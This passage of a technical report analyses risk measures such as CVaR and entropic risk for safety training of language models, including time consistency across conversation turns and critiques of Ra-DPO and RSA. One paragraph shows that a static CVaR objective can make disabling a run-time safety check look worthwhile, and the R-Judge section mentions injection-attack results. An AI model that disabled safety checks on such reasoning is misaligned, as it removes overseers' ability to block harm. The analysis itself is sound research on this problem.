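Adding harms together also faces a moral objection. Zhao notes that summing different kinds of moral value is a standard but controversial assumption, and leaves aside cases where imposing a risk on people would itself be wrong. Someone might reasonably deny that any number of slightly overconfident answers could be as bad as one suicide. A developer who agrees should not use a single additive cost for both.

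### Scores that compress severe harms

The premise that cost scores reflect true severity is the weakest in practice, because most cost models learn from comparisons, which record which response is better but not by how much. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, give the example of two improvements, fixing a spelling mistake and replacing dangerous medical advice with accurate advice. Annotators would prefer the improved response almost every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model would treat the improvements as equally large. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm trained only on comparisons can always find the model a developer would most prefer.

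*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly argues that populations with different levels of welfare can produce identical comparison data. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) argues that ranking responses in the correct order is enough for optimization methods such as choosing the best of several sampled responses. Expected cost depends on magnitudes, so it can't be calculated from the order alone.

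Suppose a cost model scores policy A's harm correctly at 10 but gives policy B's harm 20 instead of 1000.

| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, true severity | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean, compressed scores | 0.1 | 0.002 |
| CVaR at alpha = 1%, compressed scores | 10 | 0.2 |
| Square root, compressed scores | 1 | 0.2 |
| CVaR at alpha = 0.01%, compressed scores | 10 | 20 |

With the compressed scores, policy B wrongly looks 50 times safer by the mean, and CVaR at alpha = 1% doesn't correct this. CVaR at alpha = 0.01% does, because its tail is small enough to contain only the disasters.

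### A steeper scale or a risk measure

One remedy is to make the severity scale steeper and keep the plain mean. In the example, raising every score to the power of 6.6 would restore the true ratio between the two harms. But scoring a harm 10% too high would raise its cost by almost 90%. The transformation also can't distinguish between harms that the cost model scores identically.

Collecting better judgments of severity is safer. Whitfill and Slocum showed five annotators more than 25,000 pairs of responses and asked how much they would pay to replace one response with the other. This took about 6–10% longer than ordinary comparisons. A model trained on these amounts predicted the amounts for unseen pairs with 56% lower squared error than a model trained on comparisons. The method is promising, but the paper's examples show ordinary differences in quality, such as a full answer against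 an error message. It is unclear whether annotators could consistently price a harm that is 100 or 10,000 times worse than another.

A steeper scale also requires deciding whether to cap severity. Beckstead and Thomas show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that theories of value face problems with either choice. Without a cap, a tiny chance of an enormous harm can outweigh every other consideration, while a cap gives harms near it almost the same score, even when one is much worse than another.

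For conversations, the developer should rescale the total cost, not the cost of each turn. If two turns each have a cost of 3, squaring each cost and then adding gives 18, while squaring the total gives 36. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that ordinary step-by-step rewards can't express the standard risk-averse utility functions, including the exponential.

The other remedy, a risk measure on the existing scale, relies less on magnitudes. If the scores are in the right order, CVaR selects the same worst responses however much the scale is compressed. Sun and colleagues use ranks in CurveRL partly because miscalibrated pass rates keep the same ranks as long as their order is right. But if alpha is larger than the frequency of the severe harm, the tail also includes moderate harms, and the compressed magnitudes matter again.

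A steeper severity scale works better when people can agree on how much worse one harm is than another, because mean severity then gives each response a fixed penalty and satisfies the independence axiom. A risk measure is more useful when only the ranking of harms is reliable or when the mix of prompts may change.

### Limits on the probability of severe harm

A simpler alternative is to choose a severity threshold s and limit how often any response exceeds it:

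P(c(X, Y) > s) ≤ p

Limiting the probability that a response's severity exceeds a threshold s to at most p is a cap on expected cost, where responses above the threshold score 1 and all others score 0. A developer can therefore enforce it with the same kind of multiplier as Safe RLHF, and only has to judge which responses are above the threshold. Any mixture of policies that meet the limit also meets it, which isn't true of a cap on CVaR. The limit is equivalent to requiring VaR at alpha = p to be no higher than s.

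The limit therefore misses the same problems as VaR. Suppose at most one response in 100,000 may have a cost above 100. Policy B fails, and policies A and C pass. But a policy would also pass if every response had a cost of 99, or if one response in 200,000 had a cost of a million. Training could also meet the limit by making harmful responses just mild enough to fall below the threshold.

Several thresholds would reduce these problems. A developer might allow at most one response in 1,000 to have a cost above 5, one in 100,000 to have a cost above 100, and one in 10 million to have a cost above 10,000. The first limit would also exclude policy A and the policy with a cost of 99 in every response. Each limit needs its own multiplier and enough examples near its threshold for the cost model to classify them correctly. The limits would still treat all costs above the highest threshold alike,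 however severe the harm.

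## Why a risk preference can reverse during a conversation

Each message in a conversation changes how likely a severe outcome is. If a developer measures risk with CVaR, the choice that looks safer before the conversation starts can look riskier partway through. Entropic risk avoids this reversal, and a theorem from 2009 shows that very few other measures do.

### One conversation judged at two points

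Suppose that people ask a chatbot about their medicines. In 90% of conversations the questions are routine and the cost is 0. In the other 10%, the conversation turns sensitive because the user asks how much of a medicine would be dangerous. The model can then refuse or answer:

- Refusing has a cost of 3, because many of these users have a good reason to ask.
- Answering has a cost of 20 in the 10% of cases where the user comes to harm, and 0 in the rest.

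Before the conversation starts, a policy of refusing has a 10% chance of a loss of 3, so its CVaR at alpha = 10% is 3. A policy of answering has a 1% chance of a loss of 20. Its worst tenth of conversations contains one with a loss of 20 for every nine with no loss, so its CVaR is 2. A developer who minimizes CVaR therefore plans for the model to answer.

Once the conversation has turned sensitive, refusing still has a CVaR of 3. But answering now has a 10% chance of a loss of 20, so every outcome in the worst tenth is a disaster and the CVaR of answering is 20. CVaR at the same alpha now favors refusing.

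The preference reverses because CVaR averages over different outcomes at the start of the conversation than it does inside the sensitive branch. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes is the whole sensitive branch, which has a probability of 10%, because all other conversations are harmless. CVaR therefore compares the branch's average costs, which are 3 if the model refuses and 2 if it doesn't. Inside the branch, CVaR compares only the worst tenth of what can still happen, where the costs are 3 and 20. Any refusal cost between 2 and 20 would produce the same reversal.

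### Static risk, nested risk and time consistency

Let Z be the total cost of a conversation with T turns, and let Hₜ be the conversation up to turn t. A developer can apply a risk measure ρ in two ways:

- Static risk is ρ(Z), which applies the measure once to the total cost. To judge again at turn t, the developer applies ρ to the distribution of Z given Hₜ.
- Nested risk works backwards from the end. It starts with R_T = Z, then sets Rₜ = ρ(Rₜ₊₁ | Hₜ) at each earlier turn until it reaches R₀.

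Bäuerle and Glauner define nested risk for costs that arrive at every step, adding each step's cost before applying the measure. With a translation-invariant measure, this gives the same answer, because costs from earlier turns are constants when the developer judges later ones.

A family of risk measures, one for each turn, is time-consistent if

Rₜ(Z) = Rₜ(Rₜ₊₁(Z)) for every turn t before the last

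For a risk measure to be time-consistent, the risk of an uncertain outcome at turn t must equal the risk, measured at turn t, of its risk at turn t + 1. *Adapted Law Invariance and Time-Consistent Dynamic Risk Measures* (Beiglböck, Pesenti and Sylvestre, 2026) shows that this is equivalent to requiring that if outcome Z will be no riskier than outcome W at turn t + 1, whatever happens in between, then Z is no riskier than W at turn t.

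The recursion implies the rule because Rₜ is monotone. For the converse, let W be the cost Rₜ₊₁(Z), which is a known amount by turn t + 1. Z and W are equally risky at that turn, so by the rule they are also equally risky at turn t. Hence Rₜ(Z) = Rₜ(W) = Rₜ(Rₜ₊₁(Z)), which is the recursion.

Static CVaR breaks the rule in the medicine example. Refusing has the same risk as answering after a routine first turn (both are 0) and a lower risk after a sensitive one, but it has a higher risk when measured at the start of the conversation.

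### Why entropic risk gives one verdict

Entropic risk ranks options by their expected exponential cost. At the start of the medicine conversation, this is

0.9 · 1 + 0.1 · E[exp(θZ) | sensitive]

The first term is the same whether the model refuses or answers. The second term is a fixed multiple of the expected exponential cost inside the sensitive branch, so the option that is better in that branch is also better at the start. In general, averaging the exponential cost within each branch and then across branches gives its overall average, so entropic risk satisfies the recursion exactly.

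| | Refuse, at start | Answer, at start | Refuse, once sensitive | Answer, once sensitive | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.30 | 0.20 | 3 | 2 | Answer at both |
| Entropic, θ = 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 3 | 2.19 | Answer at both |
| Entropic, θ = 0.1 | 0.34 | 0.62 | 3 | 4.94 | Refuse at both |
| Worst case | 3 | 20 | 3 | 20 | Refuse at both |
| Static CVaR, alpha = 10% | 3 | 2 | 3 | 20 | Answer, then refuse |
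| Nested CVaR, alpha = 10% | 3 | 20 | 3 | 20 | Refuse at both |

The choice of θ still matters because the preferred option changes from answering to refusing at a θ of about 0.044. But this threshold is the same at both points in the conversation.

### The Kupper–Schachermayer theorem

Kupper and Schachermayer (2009), in *Representation Results for Law Invariant Time Consistent Functions*, proved that this agreement is rare. They consider a family of measures ρₜ, one for each turn, applied to bounded costs. Their conditions, converted to costs, are:

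- Every ρₜ is monotone, gives a cost of zero a risk of zero, and is translation invariant, even for amounts that become known only by turn t.
- The risk at the start, ρ₀, is law-invariant, so it depends only on the distribution of the total cost.
- The family is time-consistent, which they write as ρ₀(Z) = ρ₀(ρₜ(Z)) for every t.
- The family is relevant, meaning that any positive cost with a positive probability has a risk above zero at the start.
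- Each turn brings new randomness, rich enough to produce any distribution of costs.

Under these conditions, there must be a single θ such that

ρₜ(Z) = (1/θ) log E[exp(θZ) | Hₜ] at every turn

The limit θ = 0 gives the mean, and θ = ∞ gives the worst case. Negative values of θ also qualify, but they give risk-seeking measures that aren't convex. Only the mean and the worst case are coherent. A developer who wants a measure that is coherent, law-invariant and time-consistent must therefore choose between ignoring risk and considering only the worst possible response.

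The theorem rules out CVaR at any alpha below 100%, every spectral measure except the mean, and entropic value at risk. It doesn't cover VaR, but Kupper and Schachermayer cite separate counterexamples for it. VaR isn't relevant here anyway, because it doesn't account for harms rarer than alpha.

If a measure fails the theorem's conditions, its preference reverses in some conversations but not all. The square-root distortion favors refusing at both points in the medicine example. But its preference reverses in the previous section's example, where half the traffic always has a cost of 4, if the first turn reveals which half a conversation belongs to.

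The later measures don't have to resemble the first one, but a developer still can't fix CVaR by choosing a different measure for the sensitive branch. Judging that branch by its mean cost would make the later preference agree with the first in the medicine example. But if every routine conversation had a cost of 30, those conversations would fill the worst tenth, and CVaR at the start would be 30 whether the model refused or answered. The right measure for the sensitive branch would therefore depend on the cost of routine conversations that hadn't taken place.

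This reversal is another form of the failure of independence described in the previous section. Kupper and Schachermayer cite work by Mark Machina and others showing that preferences that violate independence become inconsistent over time, at least if people don't update them suitably.

Much of the theorem's force comes from translation invariance. In a companion result, Kupper and Schachermayer replace it with strict monotonicity and continuity conditions, and a much larger family qualifies:

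ρ(Z) = u⁻¹(E[u(Z)])

where u is any continuous, strictly increasing function. Minimizing the mean of a steeper severity scale, such as the square of a nonnegative total cost, is therefore also time-consistent. With most such scales, though, harm earlier in the conversation can change which option is better later. With entropic risk, an earlier cost multiplies every option's expected exponential cost by the same factor, so it never affects the choice.

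### The idea of the proof

Beiglböck and colleagues give a shorter proof that needs only one intermediate point in the conversation. It has four steps:

1. Suppose the remaining cost is independent of what happened in the first turn. Its risk must then be the same after every first turn. Otherwise, a developer could pick two equally likely groups of first turns with different later risks, and compare a cost that applies only after one group with the same cost applied only after the other. The two totals would have the same distribution but different risks at the start, which law invariance forbids.
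2. A developer can therefore replace each branch of the conversation with a certain cost equal to that branch's risk, and the risk at the start stays the same.
3. A classical theorem by Kolmogorov, Nagumo and de Finetti shows that a measure with this replacement property has the form u⁻¹(E[u(Z)]), unless it is the worst case.
4. Adding a constant m to every cost must add m to the risk. This is possible only if u(x + m) = a(m) · u(x) + b(m). Adding m and then n is the same as adding m + n, so a(m + n) = a(m) · a(n), which means that a(m) = exp(θm) for some θ. If θ is zero, u is a straight line and the measure is the mean. Otherwise u is an exponential curve and the measure is entropic risk.

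CVaR fails at the second step because, when the model answers, replacing the sensitive branch with a guaranteed cost of 20 raises the CVaR at the start from 2 to 20.

Kupper and Schachermayer's original proof builds distributions out of coin flips. It starts with a flip that adds or subtracts a small amount, then subtracts the flip's risk so that the result has a risk of zero. For some θ, entropic risk assigns this flip the same risk as the measure does. By time consistency, a long series of these adjusted flips also has a risk of zero, even if a rule determines when to stop. With suitable stopping rules, such a series can approximate any bounded distribution, a technique known as Skorohod embedding. The risks of tiny flips therefore determine the risk of any bounded distribution, and in the limit they match entropic risk.

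### How nesting shrinks the tail

Nested CVaR is time-consistent by construction. In the medicine example, the nested risk of answering is 20 inside the sensitive branch. The conversation has a 10% chance of reaching that branch, so the nested risk at the start is also 20, and the model refuses at both points.

The drawback is that the effective tail is much smaller than the stated alpha suggests. Answering causes harm in 1% of conversations, so its static CVaR at alpha = 1% is also 20. In this example, applying alpha = 10% at each of two turns has the same effect as applying alpha = 1% once to the whole conversation.

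In the weighting definition of CVaR, each case can count for up to 1/alpha times its normal share. Nesting applies such a weight at every step and multiplies the weights, so after k steps a case can count for up to 1/alphaᵏ times its normal share. Nested CVaR at alpha is therefore at most static CVaR at alphaᵏ. It reaches this limit when the harm requires a bad outcome with probability alpha at every step. With alpha at 10%, five turns can shrink the effective tail to one conversation in 100,000. If the developer counts each token as a step, a 100-token response can shrink the tail to 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes nested CVaR close to a worst-case measure.

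*Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Rigter, 2022) illustrates the effect with two random steps and four equally likely endings. The two worst endings have losses of 4 and 2, so static CVaR at alpha = 50% is their average, 3. Nested CVaR is 4, the loss in the worst quarter of cases. Rigter concludes that nested risk can be much more conservative than static risk and is harder to interpret.

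Nested CVaR isn't always more conservative than static CVaR. Suppose that one conversation in ten always has a cost of 1, and each of the others has a 5% chance of a cost of 10 and otherwise a cost of 0. If the first turn reveals which kind of conversation it is, nested CVaR at alpha = 10% is 5, slightly below the static value of 5.05.

A developer could compensate by using a larger alpha at each turn. Keeping the effective tail at 1% or more over ten turns would require an alpha of about 63% per turn. But a harm that depends on a single turn would then count for at most 1.6 times its normal share, giving little protection against one disastrous message.

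### Equal cost distributions with different nested risks

Nested CVaR also depends on when the uncertainty resolves. Suppose another chatbot's conversations are all routine until the last message, which has a 1% chance of a cost of 20. Its total cost has the same distribution as that of the chatbot that answers sensitive questions, but its nested CVaR is 2 rather than 20 because all the uncertainty resolves in a single step. Splitting a turn into smaller steps can also change the nested CVaR, even if the text stays the same.

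*RA-PbRL* (Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues, 2024), a paper on learning from human comparisons of whole sequences of actions, describes two policies that act identically for two steps and differently in the third. Their total rewards have the same distribution, so people comparing complete sequences can't tell the policies apart. At alpha = 20%, both have a static CVaR of 0.41, but their nested CVaRs are 0.33 and 0.36. Because these are rewards, a developer who trained on nested CVaR would prefer the policy with 0.36, for a reason that ratings of finished conversations couldn't reveal.

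Beiglböck and colleagues don't regard this as a defect. They argue that ordinary law invariance is a strong requirement, because it treats a risk that becomes clear early the same as one that stays hidden until the end. They propose adapted law invariance, which lets the risk depend on both the distribution of the total cost and how information about it arrives. For measures that satisfy relevance and a technical continuity condition, they prove that the time-consistent ones with this property are exactly those built by nesting law-invariant measures. Nested CVaR and nested spectral measures both qualify.

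Nested CVaR assigns the higher risk to the chatbot whose conversations provide a warning, even though an early warning can make a chatbot safer in practice by giving a developer the chance to bring in a person.

A nested objective can also use a different risk measure at each step. If the user's prompt counts as the first step, two of the objectives from earlier in the report are nested and time-consistent. The per-prompt tail takes the CVaR of the responses to each prompt and then the mean over prompts. The tail of prompt averages takes the mean for each prompt first and then the CVaR over prompts. The pooled tail is the best fit for rare severe harm in other respects, but preferences based on it can reverse.

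### Whether the reversal matters

One view is that the reversal is harmless because fine-tuning fixes what the model will do in every situation, including the sensitive branch, and the trained policy doesn't reconsider its plans. Rigter notes that the best policy for a static measure may have to depend on the history as well as the current state. This is difficult for many robots, but a language model already reads the whole conversation before it replies.

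The original plan can also cause less harm. Over 1,000 conversations, the expected total harm is 300 from refusing and 200 from answering. Someone responsible for all the conversations therefore has a reason to prefer answering, and seeing one of them turn sensitive gives no new information about the policy.

However, people also judge models partway through a conversation. The nine routine conversations that made the plan look safe do not protect a user who has just asked about a dangerous dose. Safety tests often begin with difficult prompts, so they start inside the sensitive branch. A policy trained to keep CVaR at or below 2.5 would pass when judged from the start, with a score of 2, but fail such a test with a score of 20.

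The reversal also causes problems when something reconsiders the plan during the conversation, such as a run-time check that estimates tail risk before each step. A check that used CVaR at alpha = 10% would block the answer, raising the CVaR at the start from the planned 2 to 3. Judged from the start, disabling the check would be worthwhile even if it added a cost of 0.9 to every conversation, because 2.9 is less than 3. Over 1,000 conversations, disabling it at that cost would raise the expected total cost from 300 to 1,100.

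A weaker form of consistency requires only that a policy be acceptable now if it is sure to be acceptable later, and unacceptable now if it is sure to be unacceptable later. Kupper and Schachermayer mention a result by Stefan Weber that law-invariant convex measures with this property are shortfall risk measures, a family that includes the expectiles described earlier. CVaR lacks even this weaker property. In the earlier mixture of policies B and F, each policy met a cap of 10 but the mixture scored 14.95. If the first turn revealed which policy was in use, the developer would reject the system at the start despite knowing that it would be acceptable one turn later, whichever policy appeared.

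If nothing will override the policy, the reversal alone is a weak reason to give up static CVaR. The stronger concern is that routine conversations can mask a dangerous response in a sensitive one. A developer can address this by computing a separate tail for conversations that have already turned sensitive. In the medicine example, CVaR at alpha = 10% would then favor refusing from the outset, although the preference could still reverse at a later turn.

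## Optimizing a risk measure over tokens and turns

Reinforcement learning usually improves a policy one step at a time, by finding the choice that leads to the best future. A step can be a token, a turn or a whole conversation. This choice doesn't affect the objective when it is the mean cost, because averaging within steps and then across them gives the overall average, but it can change the objective when it is CVaR. A popular step-by-step method for CVaR gives wrong answers.

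### What counts as a step

Within a response, the token that the policy chooses determines the next state, so the only randomness comes from the policy's sampling. Between turns, the user's reply adds randomness that the policy can influence but not control. For an AI agent, tool results do the same.

For a single prompt and a single score, a policy can remove its own randomness by always giving the best-scoring response. Its score then has no spread, and every monotone risk measure ranks it first. For single responses, risk measures rank policies differently mainly because the KL penalty keeps the policy random or because training is imperfect. In a conversation, they can rank policies differently even if the policies never sample at random.

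### Carrying a budget through the conversation

In 2011, Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott published a sound way to minimize static CVaR step by step. *Reward Redistribution for CVaR MDPs using a Bellman Operator on L-infinity* (Muni, Taboga and colleagues, 2026) describes and extends it. Bäuerle and Ott's method starts from the threshold form of CVaR. For a fixed threshold η, it minimizes the expected excess, E[max(Z − η, 0)], where Z is the total cost of the conversation.

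Only one fact about past costs affects the final excess, which is how much of η is left. Call this remaining budget b. It starts at η and falls by the cost of each turn. If v(H, b) is the lowest expected excess achievable from a conversation H with budget b, then

v(H, b) = min over responses of E[v(H′, b − c)]

where c is the cost of the turn and H′ is the conversation after it. At the end, v is max(−b, 0), the amount by which the conversation has overspent. This is an ordinary recursion for an average, so standard methods can solve it. The developer then repeats the calculation for different values of η and keeps the one with the lowest CVaR.

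Consider a conversation with two turns and alpha = 10%. In 5% of conversations, the first response contains an error that costs 10. The user then asks about a dangerous dose, and the costs are those of the earlier medicine example: 3 for refusing, and a 10% chance of 20 for answering. With η = 3, the second turn looks like this:

| Cost of first turn | Budget left | Expected excess if the model refuses | Expected excess if it answers | Better choice |
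|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 1.7 | Refuse |
| 10 | −7 | 10 | 9 | Answer |

The expected excess at the start is 0.05 · 9 = 0.45, so CVaR is 3 + 0.45/0.1 = 7.5. No other threshold gives a lower value. Always refusing would give a CVaR of 8, and always answering 20.5. The best policy therefore has to depend on what happened in the first turn, even though the second question is the same.

The example also shows that under static CVaR, an earlier mistake can make the policy less cautious. Once a conversation has used up its budget, every further unit of cost counts equally, so the policy minimizes the mean. It answers the dangerous question because answering has an average cost of 2, while refusing has a cost of 3. Lowering alpha to 0.5% corrects this here. Refusing in both cases is then best, because it reduces the cost of the worst conversations from 30 to 13.

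Muni and colleagues note that most policy-gradient methods for CVaR search only among policies that ignore the past. A language model that sees the same text as the cost model could in principle work out the remaining budget, but it would have to learn how from few examples. It can't work out the budget if the early turns no longer fit in its context, or if the harm happened outside the conversation.

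### Charging each turn for its share of the excess

Bäuerle and Ott's recursion applies a penalty only at the end. A policy that makes a serious mistake in the first of twenty turns gets no signal until the last one, which makes it hard to learn which turn was responsible.

Muni and colleagues spread the excess over the steps instead. Converted to costs and without discounting, the charge for a turn with cost c and budget b is

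max(c − b, 0) − max(−b, 0)

This is the increase in excess loss during that turn. In the example, an error in the first turn takes the budget from 3 to −7, so that turn's penalty is 7. If the model then answers and the user comes to harm, the second turn's penalty is 20. The penalties total 27, which is the final excess for a conversation with a total loss of 30. When η is at least 0, the penalties always add up to the final excess, so the best policy does not change.

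The new form also solves a problem in tasks with no fixed end, where algorithms discount later rewards. If the predicted values must stay within fixed limits, the original recursion's only solution is zero everywhere, so a learning algorithm could settle on predicting no excess at all. With the redistributed charges, the only solution within those limits is the correct one. A conversation with a fixed last turn doesn't have this problem, because the excess at that turn sets the recursion's final value.

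The experiments used a small grid where a simulated robot had to reach a goal while avoiding craters. The penalty was 1 for each step and 10 for each crater, and the robot sometimes moved in the wrong direction. The algorithm tracked about 5,000 budget levels and, from a single training run, produced policies for alphas from 1% to 100%. As alpha fell, the robot took a longer route with fewer craters. The theoretical bound on the error from rounding the budget is proportional to the gap between levels divided by alpha, so the same guarantee needs levels 100 times as close together at alpha = 1% as it does for the mean (alpha = 100%).

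There are too many possible conversations to store a value for each one, so a language model would need a network to predict the values. Muni and colleagues leave that to future work. The per-turn penalty is easy to compute and could be used in training now.

### Why tracking the risk level fails

Another approach keeps track of a changing alpha instead of a budget. It attracted researchers because alpha always lies between 0 and 1, while a budget can be any number. It builds on a correct formula for the CVaR of a fixed policy. Suppose the next state is s with probability p(s), and let ζ(s) be the share of the worst fraction alpha that comes from state s. Then CVaR is

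max over ζ of Σ ζ(s) · CVaR of the remaining cost in s, at level alpha · ζ(s)/p(s)

where no level may exceed 1. If a state supplies a large share of the tail, the formula looks at a large fraction of the outcomes in that state.

Yinlam Chow and colleagues (2015) used this formula to choose actions as well. Their algorithm works backwards, picking the action with the lowest CVaR at each state and level. Several later methods copied it. Hau, Delage and colleagues showed that the result can be wrong however finely the algorithm divides the levels (*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes*, 2023).

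Their counterexample has a single decision. Here it is at alpha = 50%, converted to costs with 100 added so that none is negative. Half of all cases are fixed and always cost 90. In the other half, the policy chooses between a gamble, which costs 150 with probability 40% and 0 otherwise, and a safe action, which always costs 100.

If the policy plays safe, every case in the worst half has a cost of 100, so CVaR is 100. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 20% of all cases with a cost of 150 and another 30% with a cost of 90. CVaR is then 114, so playing safe is best.

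The recursion returns 96. Let ζ be the share of the tail that comes from the cases with a choice. Because alpha and the probability of those cases are both 50%, ζ is also the level at which the algorithm evaluates the choice. Playing safe gives a total of 90 + 10ζ, and gambling gives 150 − 90ζ when ζ is at least 0.4. The algorithm calculates the total as if the policy played safe when ζ is below 0.6 and gambled when it is above, so the worst total it finds is 96, at ζ = 0.6. But ζ is only a device for calculating CVaR, so the real policy can't base its choice on it, and neither choice achieves 96.

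Godbout and Durand (2025), in *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions*, trace such errors to a mismatch between the level at which the policy chose its action and the level that the action produces. Here, the policy plays safe at ζ = 0.6. But playing safe means that the cases with a choice make up the whole tail, so the true level is 1, and at that level the policy would have gambled. They also prove that the recursion can underestimate the policy's CVaR but never overestimate it, so any error makes the policy look safer than it is.

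The method also cannot provide one hoped-for benefit, a single policy that is optimal for every starting alpha. In a version of the example with a third action, the best choice is different for starting alphas of 25%, 50% and 75%. But the policy reaches the decision with a level of 0.5 in all three cases, so no rule that depends only on the state and the current level can make all three choices. Godbout and Durand recommend training a separate policy for each target alpha.

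Risk-conditioned RLHF, described earlier, also trains one policy for many alphas, but it is unaffected because it keeps alpha fixed throughout the response and doesn't use this recursion. Hau and colleagues point out that budget methods are unaffected too. They found that a similar recursion for entropic value at risk fails even when the policy is fixed, while one for VaR works. The VaR formula uses the most favorable levels, not the least favorable, so the levels and actions can be optimized together without conflict.

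### Policy gradients on whole conversations

A developer can avoid these recursions by treating the conversation as one step. The policy completes a batch of conversations, the cost model scores each one, and the CVaR gradient becomes

∇CVaR = (1/alpha) · E[max(Z − η, 0) · Σ ∇log π(Yₜ | Hₜ)]

where Yₜ is the response in turn t, Hₜ is the conversation before it, and the sum covers all turns. The user's replies don't appear in the sum, because the chance of a given reply to a given conversation doesn't depend on the policy's parameters.

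This gradient is correct for static CVaR if three conditions hold. The model must condition on the whole conversation, or it may be unable to represent the best policy. The excess must be computed from the total cost, because summing a separate excess for each turn gives a different objective. The simulated users must also respond to the policy's output. If their messages are prerecorded, training omits the follow-up question that a dangerous hint would have prompted.

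A critic is also safe to use if it predicts the expected excess for a fixed η, because that quantity is an average and can be built up turn by turn. A critic that predicts the CVaR of the remaining conversation and passes it back from turn to turn computes nested risk instead.

RA-RLHF and risk-conditioned RLHF both work on whole responses, so they also avoid the failed recursion. But they treat each response as a single step and don't account for what the user does next. The main drawback of extending them to conversations is that every token in a bad conversation would be penalized equally. The per-turn charges could reduce this problem, because later turns can't cause an earlier turn to exceed its risk budget.

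### Ra-DPO and token-level risk

Two methods by overlapping groups of researchers take the opposite approach and apply a nested risk measure at every token. Both build on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the best RLHF policy for the reward gives r = β log(π/π₀) plus a constant for each prompt. DPO puts this into the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the loss −log σ(u), with

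u = β log[π(y₁ | x)/π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x)/π₀(y₂ | x)]

Here y₁ is the response people preferred, y₂ is the other one, and σ(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)).

*Risk-aware Direct Preference Optimization under Nested Risk Measure* (Ra-DPO) begins with a recursion over tokens:

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + Φ(V(s′)), with V(s) = E[Q(s, a)]

The state s is the text so far, a is the next token, s′ is the text with a added, R is the reward for the token, and Φ is a risk measure such as CVaR or entropic risk. Taken literally, this recursion ignores risk and reduces to the recursion for the mean. Once s and a are known, s′ is certain, so V(s′) is a fixed number and Φ leaves it unchanged.

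The paper then rewrites the recursion as

Q̃(s, a) = Φ(Ṽ(s, a, a′))

where a′ is the token after a, and Ṽ includes the rewards already earned. The policy hasn't sampled a′ yet, so Φ now has some randomness to act on. The method compares each token's value with Φ applied to the values of all the tokens that could have taken its place. Replacing values with log-probability ratios, as DPO does, leads to the loss −log σ(u − δ), where

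δ = β · D(x, y₂) − β · D(x, y₁)

D(x, y) = Σ Φ(log[π₀(z | s)/π(z | s)]), summed over the positions in y

At each position, Φ is taken over tokens z drawn from the reference policy. A second version of the loss multiplies δ by an adjustable weight and treats D(x, y₁) as a constant during each update, so training lowers only D(x, y₂).

If Φ is the mean, D is the KL divergence summed over every position in the response. If Φ is CVaR or entropic risk, D is a KL-like measure that gives extra weight to some tokens. Either way, D measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference, and the formula no longer includes costs.

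The experiments match this description. On movie reviews with GPT-2 Large, and on Anthropic's HH dataset with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters, Ra-DPO generally predicted human preferences as well as or better than TDPO, an earlier token-level version of DPO, and drifted less from the reference model. It also had the highest length-adjusted win rate on a general test of instruction following, with 55.7% against 52.2% for the second version of TDPO and 44.7% for DPO. But the paper presents these as win rates over GPT-4 Turbo, which are implausibly high for such small models and cast doubt on the comparison, and none of the tests measured severe harm.

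### RSA and the missing harm score

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization via Risk-aware Stepwise Alignment*, extend Ra-DPO to safety. Their method, RSA, follows an earlier one called SACPO in training first for helpfulness and then for harmlessness. In theory, RSA maximizes reward subject to a limit on cost, and the cost has its own token-level recursion:

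Q̃(s, a) = Φ(Ṽ(s, a, a′)), with Ṽ equal to the cost at the end of the response

RSA's stated aim is to suppress harmful behavior that is rare but severe. Its training loss is the second version of the Ra-DPO loss, with the policy from the helpfulness stage as the reference. The harmlessness stage uses pairs of responses in which annotators marked one as less harmful. Like other comparisons, these labels don't record severity. The risk measure applies only to the log-probability ratios. RSA therefore penalizes unusual drift directly but can reduce severe harm only indirectly, by learning from the preferences.

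Even the drift penalty is hard to interpret, because the derivation replaces −Φ(log[π/π₀]) with Φ(log[π₀/π]). The two are equal when Φ is the mean but generally not when it is CVaR or entropic risk, because reversing the sign swaps the two tails.

Whether CVaR averages the highest or the lowest log ratios could matter a great deal for safety. Suppose the reference gives a dangerous token a probability of 1%, and training cuts it to 0.0001%. The log ratio is 9.2 for that token and about −0.01 for the rest, with a mean of 0.08. If CVaR at 1% averages the highest ratios, it is 9.2, so it would penalize removing the dangerous token more than 100 times as strongly as the mean does. If it averages the lowest, it is −0.01 and hardly penalizes the removal. The formula for the best policy also has a plus sign on the cost where the derivation gives a minus, but this seems to be a notation error, since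 training still favors the less harmful response in each pair.

For their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 pairs from a Safe RLHF dataset. They tested it for helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and for harmlessness on 83 adversarial prompts, using DeepSeek-R1 as the judge. RSA balanced the two better than SACPO, Ra-DPO or the published Safe RLHF models. The comparison with SACPO is the most informative because the two methods used nearly identical training settings. It suggests that the extra penalty helps with ordinary harms. It can't show much about rare ones, because a failure that occurs once in 10,000 responses would have less than a 1% chance of appearing in 83 responses.

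### What R-Judge measures

RSA's other main result comes from R-Judge, a collection of 569 recorded interactions covering 27 risk scenarios. Zhang and colleagues report classification scores on it. Recall is the share of unsafe records that the model flags, specificity is the share of safe records that it passes, and F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. R-Judge therefore appears to test whether a model recognizes risk in someone else's conversation, not how it behaves in its own. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless present it as a test of whether a model stays safe over a long conversation.

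The table shows results under injection attacks, with Llama-3-8B-Instruct as the starting model. The reported percentages fit 200 unsafe and 214 safe records, which lets us calculate accuracy and add a trivial rule for comparison.

| Method | F1 | Recall | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 56.0% | 64.0% | 39.7% | 51.4% |
| Ra-DPO, entropic | 59.0% | 71.5% | 34.1% | 52.2% |
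| Ra-DPO, CVaR | 60.3% | 72.5% | 36.4% | 53.9% |
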